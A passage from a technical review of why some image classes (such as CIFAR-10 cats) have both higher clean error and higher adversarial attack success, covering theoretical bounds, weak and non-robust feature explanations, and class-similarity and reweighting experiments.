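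The proof first expands the target region until it behaves like a set covering half the cube. An extra distance of just over √(ln(1/V₀)/π) is enough, which is 0.86 if the region covers a tenth of the cube and 1.48 if it covers a thousandth. This distance does not grow with the number of pixels, so the extra distortion per pixel that a targeted attack needs, compared with an untargeted one, approaches zero as the number of pixels increases.

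CIFAR-10 images are too small for this limit to be very informative, since the extra 0.86 already exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The trend with resolution also depends on how distortion is measured. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured it as the mean squared change per pixel value, and found that the extra distortion needed for targeted attacks shrank at higher resolutions. But if their figures for 30 kinds of food are converted into L2 distances, using the distortion at which attacks succeed on 90% of images, the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks grows from about 1.7 at 64 by 64 pixels to 3.2 at 400 by 400.

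The condition on V₀ is also questionable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial part of the cube. But accuracy depends only on the labels of realistic images, and almost all images in the cube look like noise. A network could label nearly all of those noisy images "frog", leaving very little volume for the other labels, and still classify photographs well.

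The theorem counts an attack as successful if an image that was originally a cat receives the label "dog". Another definition, based on the error region, compares the new label with the true class of the altered image. Under this definition, a successful attack must end at a point that is truly a cat but that the model labels "dog", so the attack is impossible if no such point exists. Extending the theorem to this definition therefore requires that, for every pair of source and target classes, the model mislabels some points of the source class as the target class. Such points may exist even if the corresponding cell in a confusion matrix is empty, because a thousand test images cover very little of the space.

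### When adversarial training widens the gap

Bounds that hold for every classifier cannot show what a particular kind of training does. *To be Robust or to be Fair* studies that effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its two classes are Gaussian clouds centered on opposite points, one K times as wide as the other, and a linear classifier separates them. Xu and colleagues prove that the wider class has the higher clean error under the best ordinary classifier. The best robust classifier lowers the compact class's error further and raises the wide class's error.

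In a numerical example, the compact class is centred at −2 on the line through the two centres, with a standard deviation of 1, and the wide class is centred at 2, with a standard deviation of 2. The attacker can move any image by 1. The classifier is a single threshold on this line, and the best position for the threshold depends on the aim.

| Aim | Threshold | Clean error, compact | Clean error, wide | Attack success, compact | Attack success, wide |
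|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest clean errors | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 9.7% | 20.0% |
| Equal clean errors | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 30.6% | 12.2% |

The attack in effect brings the two clouds closer together. The compact class is denser than the wide class where they now meet, so protecting it saves more images. The threshold therefore moves towards the wide class, and the gap in clean error grows from 7 to 18 points.

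Under the ordinary classifier, the wide class has more clean errors but a lower attack success rate. Under the robust classifier, it does worse on both measures. Adversarial training can therefore create a link between clean error and vulnerability that was absent before.

Sutton and colleagues' data come from standard training, so the link they found must have another source. Differences in the distance between class centres could explain the link, since moving the centres closer raises both clean error and attack success even if the spreads stay the same.

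The last row of the table illustrates a result from *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), which uses the same kind of model. Starting from the ordinary classifier, equalising the classes' clean errors and increasing robustness require moving the boundary in opposite directions. In the example, the equal-error threshold raises the average error under attack from 25.3% to 28.6%, while the robust threshold lowers it to 23.0%.

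Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, consider two Gaussian classes with the same spread, one of which is R times as common as the other. For the best linear classifier, the clean errors are

- Φ(−D + (ln R)/N) for the rare class
- Φ(−D − (ln R)/N) for the common class.

D measures how well the classifier's direction separates the classes, and N measures the size of its weights. Making the classifier robust generally changes its direction, which lowers D and raises the clean error of both classes. Robustness also lowers N, which gives the difference in class frequency more influence and moves the boundary towards the rare class.

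In the example, each image has four strong features and 48 weak ones that an attacker can reverse. The robust classifier has to ignore the weak features, so D falls from 4 to 2 and N from 8 to 1. With one class about 7.4 times as common as the other, clean error rises from under 0.1% to 50% on the rare class but stays below 0.1% on the common class. If the classes were equally common, clean error would rise to 2.3% on each.

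CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so ln R is zero and this imbalance effect cannot explain its gaps. Unequal spread, as in Xu and colleagues' model, could still explain them. Hu and colleagues, who study gaps in clean accuracy only, find that class imbalance acts differently when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian.

### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

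A large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into one that a person would call a dog. A model that then answers "dog" is correct, but the standard definition of robust error counts its answer as a mistake. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, therefore distinguish consistent attacks, which change the model's label without changing the score that determines the true label.

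They study two linear classifiers, one that gives the true labels and one that the model has learned. A consistent attack has to move parallel to the true boundary, so it can cross the model's boundary only if the two are not aligned. If w is the model's weight vector and w⊥ the part of it at right angles to the true one, a consistent L2 attack on image x exists when

r‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w · x|.

An unrestricted attack needs only r‖w‖ ≥ |w · x|. So if the two boundaries meet at an angle θ, a consistent attack with budget r is as effective as an unrestricted one with budget r sin θ.

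The same angle, θ, also determines clean error. If the images form a single Gaussian cloud centred on the true boundary, with equal spread in every direction, clean error is θ divided by 180 degrees. A clean error of 1% therefore corresponds to an angle of 1.8 degrees, and one of 10% to 18 degrees. At a budget of σ, an unrestricted attacker can change either model's label for 68% of images. A consistent attacker, who must preserve the true label, can change the model's label for 2.5% of images at 1% clean error and 24% at 10%. The less accurate model is therefore far more vulnerable, but only to label-preserving attacks. Its misalignment with the true boundary causes both its clean errors and its weakness to these attacks.

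Some of this link could again come from counting images that the model already misclassifies. To guard against this, Vilucchio and colleagues measure consistent boundary error, the share of all images that are classified correctly before a consistent attack and incorrectly after it. Dividing it by clean accuracy would give an attack success rate. They show that more training data reduces consistent robust error faster than ordinary robust error. Under their assumptions, though, even the best possible estimate from limited data stays slightly misaligned, and in high dimension a slight misalignment can be enough to make consistent attacks possible.

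The two classes in this model share one boundary and have the same spread, so the model gives no reason to expect one to be weaker than the other. It applies more naturally to comparing pairs of classes, where some true boundaries may be harder to learn than others. Nobody has a formula for the true score of a photograph, so the measure cannot be calculated directly for CIFAR-10.

### How well the theory fits real images

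The isoperimetric results are lower bounds, so a class with few clean errors can still be extremely vulnerable. For example, if thin sheets of errors ran through a Gaussian cloud of images, spaced σ apart, they might contain only 1% of the images, but no image would be more than σ/2 from an error. Robust error at a budget of σ/2 would be 100%, while the lower bound would be only 3.4%. Networks with standard training seem closer to this example than to a half-space, since attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 budget succeed on almost every image, even in classes with few clean errors.

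The guarantees may also be much weaker for photographs than for idealised clouds of points. Such arguments show that most points in a region lie near its edge, but *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that natural images may not be typical points. If natural images lie near the middle, the argument does not explain why small changes fool the model.

Correlation between pixels also weakens the bounds. For a Gaussian class, Dohmatob's σₖ must be at least the standard deviation in the direction where the class varies most, and this is larger when neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together. Suppose each CIFAR-10 pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25 and overall brightness accounts for a tenth of the total variance. Then σₖ is at least 4.4, and an L2 budget of 0.5 is at most 0.11σₖ. For a class with 10% clean error, even the sharper Gaussian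 bound then guarantees only that robust error is at least about 12%.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption behind the cube bounds by estimating how much of the cube real classes fill. They added altered copies until each class had at least 30,000 images, then drew a box around each class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume was about exp(−0.80n), a tiny fraction of the cube. At that volume, the bound on untargeted attacks would guarantee nothing until the mean squared change per pixel value reached about 0.25, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Successful attacks typically needed between 0.000001 and 0.0001. The volumes are rough estimates because they depend on the altered copies, but the mismatch is far too large for that to matter. Attacks still needed less distortion per pixel as resolution rose, so something other than this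 theorem must explain the trend.

Tian and colleagues' results for the ten CIFAR-10 classes can be used to test the half-space formula. If every class had a flat boundary and the same spread, Φ⁻¹(robust error) − Φ⁻¹(clean error) would equal r/σ for all of them. In their basic adversarially trained network, this difference ranges from 0.59 for automobiles to 1.14 for cats and deer, again with error under the weak transferred attack in place of clean error. Applying the average difference, 0.83, to every class would imply attack success rates of 28% on automobiles and 47% on cats. The rates estimated from their data were 18% and 63%.

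The formula therefore orders these two classes correctly but predicts less than half of the difference between them. Changing σ could account for the rest only if cats were about half as spread out as automobiles, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cats are difficult because they vary so much. A more natural explanation is that the same budget moves the network's scores further for cats than for automobiles, perhaps because the features it uses to recognise cats are easier to disturb.

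## Reliance on weakly relevant features as an explanation

If the same budget moves a network's scores further for cats than for automobiles, the network may be recognising the two classes by different kinds of feature. A feature is any quantity that can be computed from an image, such as the brightness of one pixel or how furry a region looks. The explanation has four steps:

1. Some classes lack a strong feature, meaning one that identifies the class reliably by itself.
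2. For those classes, the network pools many weakly relevant features, each only slightly correlated with the class.
3. What the network learns about weak features carries over less well to new images, so these classes have more clean errors.
4. A small perturbation can shift all the weak features at once, so attacks on these classes succeed more often.

In the explanation above, "weakly relevant" means only that a feature correlates weakly with the class. Research on feature selection, which looks for small sets of useful inputs, instead calls a feature weakly relevant if the best classifier can do without it because other features carry the same information. By that definition, two identical copies of a perfect feature are both weakly relevant, since the classifier could drop either one, while a feature that barely correlates with the class but adds information found nowhere else is strongly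 relevant.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The usual model of this idea comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d other features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose η is 0.1, d is 900 and p is 0.95. The strong feature then gives the right label 95% of the time, and a single weak feature only 54%. Averaging all 900 weak features reduces the noise by a factor of √d but leaves the signal at η, so the average is right with probability Φ(η√d) = Φ(3), or 99.9%. A classifier trained only for accuracy therefore does better by relying on the average.

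An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε = 2η can shift every weak feature by 0.2, which moves its mean from η to −η. The average now points to the wrong class, and its accuracy falls to 0.1%. The same budget cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which would have to move by more than 1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier escapes this problem. If its clean error is at most δ, its accuracy under attack at a budget of 2η or more is at most

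δ × p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 1% clean error can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 4% clean error can have at most 76%. At 5% clean error the limit is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using the strong feature alone.

The factor of 19 arises because some attacked images look exactly like clean images of the other class. After the attack, an image of class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1. The 5% of clean images of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong have the same combination. A classifier that labels this combination +1 resists the attack on 95% of the images of class +1 but misclassifies 5% of the clean images of class −1. Robust accuracy can therefore rise by at most 19 percentage points for each percentage point of clean error.

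In this model, when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, standard training of a linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that the trained classifier uses both kinds of feature, but the pooled weak ones dominate its decision. Adversarial training instead gives clean and robust accuracy that both equal p at any budget below 1.

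This complicates the first step of the explanation, because standard training pools weak features even when a strong one is available. The lack of a strong feature matters more under adversarial training, which discards the weak ones. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time for one class and 70% for another, the adversarially trained classifier has clean errors of 5% and 30%. This could be one reason adversarial training widens the gaps in clean accuracy between classes. But the attack success rate would be zero for both classes, so they can differ in vulnerability only if adversarial training leaves some weak features in use.

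Tsipras and colleagues also tested for this behaviour in real images, using linear classifiers that distinguish the handwritten digits 5 and 7. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the better-correlated pixels was enough to produce a robust classifier. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

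### From a trade-off to a link between classes

In the digit experiment, adding weak features made the classifier more vulnerable but reduced its clean errors. This is the opposite of the pattern across CIFAR-10 classes, where the same classes do badly on both measures. To explain that pattern, the hypothesis needs the further premise that classes relying on weak features also still have more clean errors.

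Limited training data could have this effect. The classifier must estimate from examples how each feature relates to the label, and for weak features those estimates are noisy. If it weights each feature by its average agreement with the label over n training examples, its clean accuracy is about

Φ(η√d / √(1 + 1/(nη²))).

With the 900 features above and only 100 examples, clean error rises from 0.1% to 1.7%. The attack success rate at a budget of η/2 also rises, from 7% to 17%, because the classifier gives weight to features it has estimated incorrectly. A few examples are enough to learn a strong feature, so a class that has one largely avoids both problems.

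Classes can also differ in the number and strength of their features, even with unlimited training data. If we treat each class as a separate two-way problem, such as cat or not cat, with d equally weighted features of mean η, accuracy under an L∞ attack with budget ε is Φ((η − ε)√d). The table compares four such classes.

| Features of the class | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at budget 0.05 | Attack success at 0.05 | Accuracy at budget 0.2 | Attack success at 0.2 |
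|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with η = 2 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 0.3% | 96.4% | 1.3% |
| 400 with η = 0.1 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 100 with η = 0.1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 17.8% | 15.9% | 81.1% |
| 400 with η = 0.05 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The class with one strong feature and the class with 400 features of strength 0.1 have the same clean accuracy but very different vulnerability. Clean error depends on the total evidence from the features, while vulnerability to this attack also depends on how thinly that evidence is spread across them.

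Reducing the number of features from 400 to 100 lowers clean accuracy to 84.1%. The less accurate class is more vulnerable at a budget of 0.05 (η/2) but less vulnerable at 0.2 (2η), because the larger attack reverses every feature, and 100 reversed features are weaker evidence for the wrong class than 400. The attack's success rates on the two classes cross at a budget of about 0.07.

Halving the strength of the 400 features lowers clean accuracy by the same amount, but the less accurate class is then more vulnerable at every budget. The hypothesis therefore predicts a consistent link between error and vulnerability only if hard classes have weaker features. If they have fewer features instead, the link should reverse once the budget is large enough.

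The choice of norm also matters. Against an L2 attack, it makes no difference whether the evidence comes from one feature or from 400, so the first two classes in the table are equally vulnerable. The model then reduces to the half-space case, in which a class with more clean errors always has a higher attack success rate. Sutton and colleagues used L2 attacks, so the link they found could appear even if no class relied on weak features. It therefore isn't evidence for the hypothesis.

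The formula gives a rough interpretation of the results from Tian and colleagues, who used L∞ attacks. It uses each class's error rates with and without the attack to calculate the number and strength of that class's features. In their basic adversarially trained network, cats would have nearly four times as many features as automobiles, each about a fifth as strong, which fits the pattern the hypothesis predicts. Deer had fewer clean errors than dogs but were more vulnerable, and the formula explains this by giving deer about twice as many features of roughly the same strength.

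These figures describe the data but do not test the model, because two adjustable numbers can fit any two error rates. The formula also assumes two classes. The network classified 25% of attacked cat images correctly, which is worse than chance with two labels but much better than chance with ten.

### Evidence that networks use non-robust features

The main evidence from real images concerns non-robust features, which are not necessarily weak. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, scale every feature f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then define two properties:

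- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation, so that E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but its correlation with the label disappears or reverses under attack. Each weak feature in Tsipras and colleagues' model becomes non-robust once the perturbation budget exceeds η. A strongly predictive feature can also be non-robust if a tiny change to the image reverses it.

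To test whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Take a training image and choose a target class for it.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes a standard network assign the image to the target class.
3. Relabel the image as the target class. A picture that still looks like a cat might now carry the label "ship".
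4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the target class at random. In the other, they gave every image of a class the same target, so the new network was trained to link the visible content of the images to the wrong label. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups similar ImageNet classes into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

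| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) replicated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations can also add slight traces of robust features, but Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis which found that these traces contributed only a small amount of accuracy in the random version. The fixed-target result is harder to attribute to robust features, because any that are present mostly point to the wrong class.

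The experiment is strong evidence that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help classify ordinary images. It supports the fourth step, in which attacks work by shifting features that the network uses. It fits the third step less well, because Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability to features that generalise well. The hypothesis can still hold if these features generalise worse for some classes than for others, but accuracies averaged over all classes can't show whether they do.

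In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) reached a similar conclusion from the geometry of the decision boundary. For each class, they averaged the boundary's curvature near many images and extracted the directions in which it curved most. Moving almost any image along one of these directions pushed it towards the class or away from it. For example, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes to a CIFAR-10 image of a deer made one network label it a frog. Moving an image along directions in which the boundary was nearly flat had almost no effect on its label.

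Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along selected directions. In many cases, the networks could classify well using a fairly small number of the most curved directions. Several kinds of attack concentrated their perturbations in these directions. An attack restricted to other directions needed much larger changes to succeed.

Suppressing the directions therefore reduces accuracy. Shrinking ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels wide and enlarging them again removes fine detail, including part of each perturbation. This reduced one network's accuracy on clean images from 57.8% to 48.1%, and the share of perturbed images that fooled it from 100% to 41.7%. But perturbations ten times as large, which were still small compared with the images, fooled the network 88.3% of the time despite the resizing.

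A network that needs only a few directions can still rely on many weak features, because one direction in image space can combine thousands of pixel values, just as the average in Tsipras and colleagues' model combines 900 features. Because the directions belong to particular classes, the method could show whether some classes depend on directions that are easier to exploit. Jetley and colleagues used it to explain networks' general behaviour and did not rank the classes.

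### Comparisons between classes

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) compared two classes in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*. They suspected that even adversarially trained networks rely more on high-frequency content (fine detail such as texture) for the most vulnerable classes. Many attacks mainly alter this content.

They used the discrete cosine transform to split each image into bands, numbered from 0 (coarse shapes) to 32 (fine detail). They then measured which bands an adversarially trained ResNet-18 needed to give the same label it gave the full image.

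| CIFAR-10 class | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate | Average band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 92.5% | 64.8% | 30% | 1.06 |
| Cat | 48.3% | 16.4% | 66% | 9.44 |

The attack success rates follow from the two accuracies. Nayak and colleagues interpret the last column as showing that the network relies on high frequencies to recognise cats and on low frequencies to recognise automobiles. That would fit the hypothesis if cats have no reliable coarse shape, so that the network has to use texture instead.

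However, the paper describes the measurement in two ways. Its definition removes bands from the top until the label changes. In that case, the network needs detail up to about band 9 for cats but only the coarsest outline for automobiles. Its discussion of the results instead describes a range from band 32 down to about 9 for cats and 1 for automobiles. Under that description, 9.44 is the lowest band needed, not an amount of high-frequency content, and the network needs more bands in total for automobiles.

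The second description also has a simpler possible explanation. Nayak and colleagues report that the network recognised cats fairly well from high frequencies alone, but a network that labels most unclear images "cat" would produce the same result without using any feature of cats. Medi and colleagues' networks tended to overuse the label "cat". Counting how often the network labels images of other classes "cat" when only high frequencies remain would show whether the same tendency explains Nayak and colleagues' result.

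Even if cats depend more on fine detail, high-frequency features aren't necessarily weakly correlated with the class, since a distinctive fur texture could be a strong feature. The comparison also covers only the most and least vulnerable classes, so it can't show whether the other eight follow the same pattern.

A test by Benz and colleagues covers all ten classes and suggests the opposite. They built two versions of a training set, one with mainly robust features and one with mainly non-robust features, using a method from Ilyas and colleagues. For each original image, the method starts from an unrelated image and adjusts it until a trained network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to the original. The new image contains mainly the features that a robust network uses if the trained network had adversarial training, and mainly non-robust features if it had standard training.

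Benz and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on each version and compared the accuracy of the classes. If the gaps came from hard classes relying on non-robust features, the gaps should depend strongly on which features are available. But the classes differed in accuracy with both versions. They conclude that the robustness of the features has little to do with the gaps, and attribute the gaps partly to similarity between classes.

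This is evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which all classes would be about equally easy if the network could use only robust features. It is weaker evidence against the full chain, for two reasons. First, a class without a strong feature should do badly on the robust version, and also on the non-robust version if its weak features generalise poorly. Second, the test measured only clean accuracy, so it does not show whether the classes' attack success rates depend on the type of feature.

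The two versions may not separate the features cleanly either. Crawford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on a robust version built in the same general way. The network classified 84.5% of clean images correctly, but only 2.0% under attack at a budget of 8, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks on it still seemed to use non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues conclude that these features survive in the robust version and that a network learns them again under standard training. If this also happened in Benz and colleagues' experiment, both of their networks may have relied on non-robust features, which would make similar gaps less surprising.

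### Attacks that do not use non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability can have other causes, and Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They call an adversarial example an "adversarial bug" if it exploits a blind spot of one network instead of changing a feature of the data.

Their test assumes that networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starts, learn much the same features but have different blind spots. They trained four extra copies of the attacked network, measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output, and divided that change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed class, while a score near 0 indicates a bug.

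The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, the highest of three cutoffs, for two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The attacks used targeted PGD with 100 steps.

| L∞ budget | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% |

With standard training, bugs account for most successful attacks at the smallest budget but almost none at the usual budget of 8. With adversarial training, they still account for more than a third at a budget of 8. Most of the per-class evidence comes from adversarially trained networks at about that budget, so non-robust features may explain only part of the attack success measured there. The size of that part is uncertain, because the share of bugs falls to 26.1% with a cutoff of 0.05 and to 9.0% with a cutoff of 0.01.

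Two further results suggest that bugs are a separate weakness. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated, flipped or recoloured ordinary adversarial images, 95.1% kept the target label. They also made images that fooled one network but not its copies, and 85.7% of these returned to their correct label after the same changes. Networks trained on relabelled images of this second kind reached only 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing. These perturbations therefore contained almost nothing useful for classifying ordinary images.

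Another defence that reduces bugs is sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model towards parameters that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. At a budget of 1, it raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. The perturbation needed to alter the features themselves averaged about 3 brightness levels with or without it, compared with about 13 with adversarial training.

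Crawford and colleagues give these shares for all classes together. Bugs that were equally common in every class would add to attack success without explaining the gaps between classes, but if they were more common among attacks on cats, they could explain some of the difference that the hypothesis attributes to weak features. The score Crawford and colleagues use already accounts for the original and target classes, so the same data could be broken down by class.

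*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes another explanation, based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Changing one feature then interferes with others, and attacks can exploit this interference. In mostly simplified models, the arrangement of the features predicted which classes were more susceptible. On this account, even a class with a strong feature could be vulnerable if that feature overlaps with those of other classes. The experiments show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not that it is necessary, and the paper suggests that superposition may matter most in networks with little capacity.

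### Which steps researchers have tested class by class

Researchers have compared classes directly only for the first step of this explanation, that hard classes lack strong features. Nayak and colleagues' result for cats and automobiles may support it, while Benz and colleagues' test on ten classes suggests that the type of feature matters little for clean accuracy. Neither study measured how strongly individual features correlate with each class.

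The experiments for the second step show that classifiers pool weak features or learn non-robust ones, but they do not show that classifiers do this more for hard classes. The digit experiment had only two classes, and the accuracies on relabelled images are averages across classes.

The third step has some indirect support from Sutton and colleagues' networks, which were trained to tell two classes apart and classified nearly all their training images correctly. They generalized to new images much less well for cats and dogs than for automobiles and horses. This could be because the networks relied on weak features, but two very similar classes could produce the same result for other reasons.

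For the fourth step, researchers have measured how often attacks succeed in each class, but not how far they shift the features that each class depends on. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images could be used to test the connection fairly simply. If a network relies more on non-robust features for cats than for automobiles, a network trained only on those features should keep a larger share of the usual accuracy on cats than on automobiles.

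## Experiments that change the classes or the training

Cats may be hard to classify and easy to attack simply because they look so much like dogs. The boundary between two similar classes has to run close to many images of both, which would raise both clean error and attack success. We can't distinguish this explanation from the one based on weak features using correlations between clean error and attack success. A better test is to change the classes, the images or the training and see whether clean error and attack success change together.

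### The argument from confusion between cats and dogs

Benz and colleagues find that different networks have much the same weak classes, so the cause probably lies in the dataset rather than the networks. Cat and dog, the two weakest CIFAR-10 classes, are also ones that the network often mistakes for each other. Benz and colleagues conjecture that accuracy on a class is low, with or without an attack, when another class has very similar features.

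They also looked at CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. The network often confused the classes in the "people" group with one another but almost never with reptiles.

The argument from cats and dogs is partly circular, because the evidence that the two classes are similar comes from the same confusions that the similarity is meant to explain. The CIFAR-100 groups avoid this problem because they are based on what the classes mean, not on how a network behaves. But every class shares its group with four others, so the groups show which classes the wrong predictions fall in, but not why some classes have more errors than others.

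Similarity to dogs can't fully explain the errors on cats either. If the network confused the two classes only with each other, and equally often in both directions, they would have the same clean error. Cats usually have a higher clean error than dogs, so the network must also confuse cats with other classes more often than it does dogs. When Tian and colleagues attacked 1,000 cat images, a network trained with TRADES misclassified 738 of them. It labeled only about a third of those (254) as dogs, 139 as frogs, 113 as deer and 82 as birds.

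### Retraining without the similar class

Tian and colleagues tested the role of similar classes by removing them:

1. They attacked an adversarially trained network and recorded the wrong label of each misclassified test image.
2. They removed all training images of that wrong class and trained a new network on the other nine.
3. They attacked the same test image again to see whether the new network resisted.

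The first network labelled 200 attacked cat images as dogs. After retraining without dogs, the attack failed on 119 of these images. It could still have produced another wrong label, such as "frog", because an image can lie close to several class boundaries at once. For about 60% of the 200 images, "dog" was apparently the only wrong label the attack could produce.

The experiment lacks a control. Some of the 119 cats might have recovered if the network had been retrained on all ten classes from a different random start. Retraining without trucks would also have shown whether it matters which class is missing. The 200 cats may include some that the first network misclassified even without an attack. On the TRADES network, for example, 88 cats were labelled "dog" before the attack and 254 after it.

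The effect on the whole class is also uncertain. The adversarially trained networks in the same paper misclassified 65% to 75% of all attacked cats, so 119 recoveries would be about a sixth of the failures. Tian and colleagues don't report how many other cats became vulnerable after retraining, or whether clean error on cats fell. The result is good evidence that the presence of dogs helps attacks on cats, but it doesn't show that the same change reduces both clean and adversarial error.

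### Changing the background

A second experiment made some classes more alike without changing the objects in the images. Tian and colleagues gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, one colour for some digits and another for the rest. For example, 2 and 3 shared a background colour, but 2 and 5 did not. The researchers then trained and attacked a network with an L∞ budget of 0.5, larger than the usual 0.3.

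Under attack, the network confused digits that shared a background. The backgrounds affected its errors on clean images much less, and they barely affected the accuracy of a network with standard training. So a property shared by two classes can determine which wrong labels an attack produces while hardly affecting error on clean images.

The background narrowed down the possible digits in test images as well as training images, so the association between digits and backgrounds was real within this dataset, although Tian and colleagues suggest that the network learned a false one. Such a cue is useful to a network that has to withstand large perturbations, because a big difference in colour is harder to erase than the details of a pen stroke.

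They also replaced the backgrounds of all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test cats with white, because the cat images that best resisted attack had pure white backgrounds. The table shows the results on the TRADES network under the version of PGD that rescales the network's raw scores. The network in the last row was also trained with a different loss, described below. The attack success rates follow from the two accuracies.

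| Cat images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Labelled "dog" under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original background | 71.0% | 26.2% | 63% | 254 |
| White background | 74.2% | 40.3% | 46% | 136 |
| White background, adjusted training | 75.8% | 43.5% | 43% | 84 |

Clean accuracy rose by only about 3 points, but accuracy under attack rose by 14. If the attack had still succeeded on 63% of the correctly classified cats, the higher clean accuracy would have raised accuracy under attack to only about 27%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from a lower attack success rate.

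This does not prove that cluttered backgrounds make cats vulnerable, because the network may have learned to associate white backgrounds with cats. A white background would then protect cats and make other animals look more like them. Testing dogs on white backgrounds would reveal such a bias. A white background also limits the attack if pixel values have to stay within their normal range, because the attack can darken a white pixel but not brighten it. A plain grey background would avoid that problem.

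### Weakening the protection of dogs

TRADES adds two terms to make its training loss. The first is the ordinary loss on clean images, and the second penalises any difference between the network's output on an image and on its perturbed version. A number β sets the weight of the second term. Tian and colleagues gave each class its own β, so that the loss for class c became

L(x, y) + β_c × max over δ of KL(F(x), F(x + δ)),

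where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They kept β at 6 for nine classes and reduced it to 0.5 for dogs.

Accuracy on attacked cats rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, although the change applied only to the loss on dogs. Accuracy on attacked dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%. One would expect this if the two classes share a boundary, because training that protects dogs less can let the boundary move towards dogs and away from cats.

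Dogs lost slightly more robustness than cats gained, so the change made the two classes more equal without making them more robust on average. Reducing β for a dissimilar class, such as truck, would show whether cats benefit only when a similar class loses protection.

### Giving weak classes more weight

Fairness-oriented training, which is meant to narrow the gaps between classes, can also test whether high clean error causes vulnerability. If so, lowering a class's clean error should also lower its attack success rate.

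Benz and colleagues did this by changing the weight of each class in the loss. All weights began at 1. After each pass over the training data, a class with below-average accuracy gained 0.05 and a class with above-average accuracy lost 0.05. (They had first tried to use the confusion matrix to adjust the loss, but this either reduced overall accuracy considerably or did little for the weak classes.)

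Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FERD*, describe two other approaches. Fair Robust Learning, from Xu and colleagues' *To be Robust or to be Fair*, sets fairness constraints and adjusts decision margins and class weights when training violates them. Balance adversarial training varies the strength of the training attack by class and encourages a more even spread over the classes.

FERD trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger robust "teacher" when the original training images are unavailable. A third network, the generator, makes synthetic images for the student to learn from. When each class had the same number of images, students were weak on the same classes as their teacher but had larger gaps between classes. Li and colleagues made two changes to reduce these gaps.

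First, they attacked the synthetic images and measured the margin by which the teacher's score for the correct class exceeded its highest score for any wrong class. Classes with a smaller average margin received more images. The weakest class ended up with about 31% of the images, compared with 10% under an equal split.

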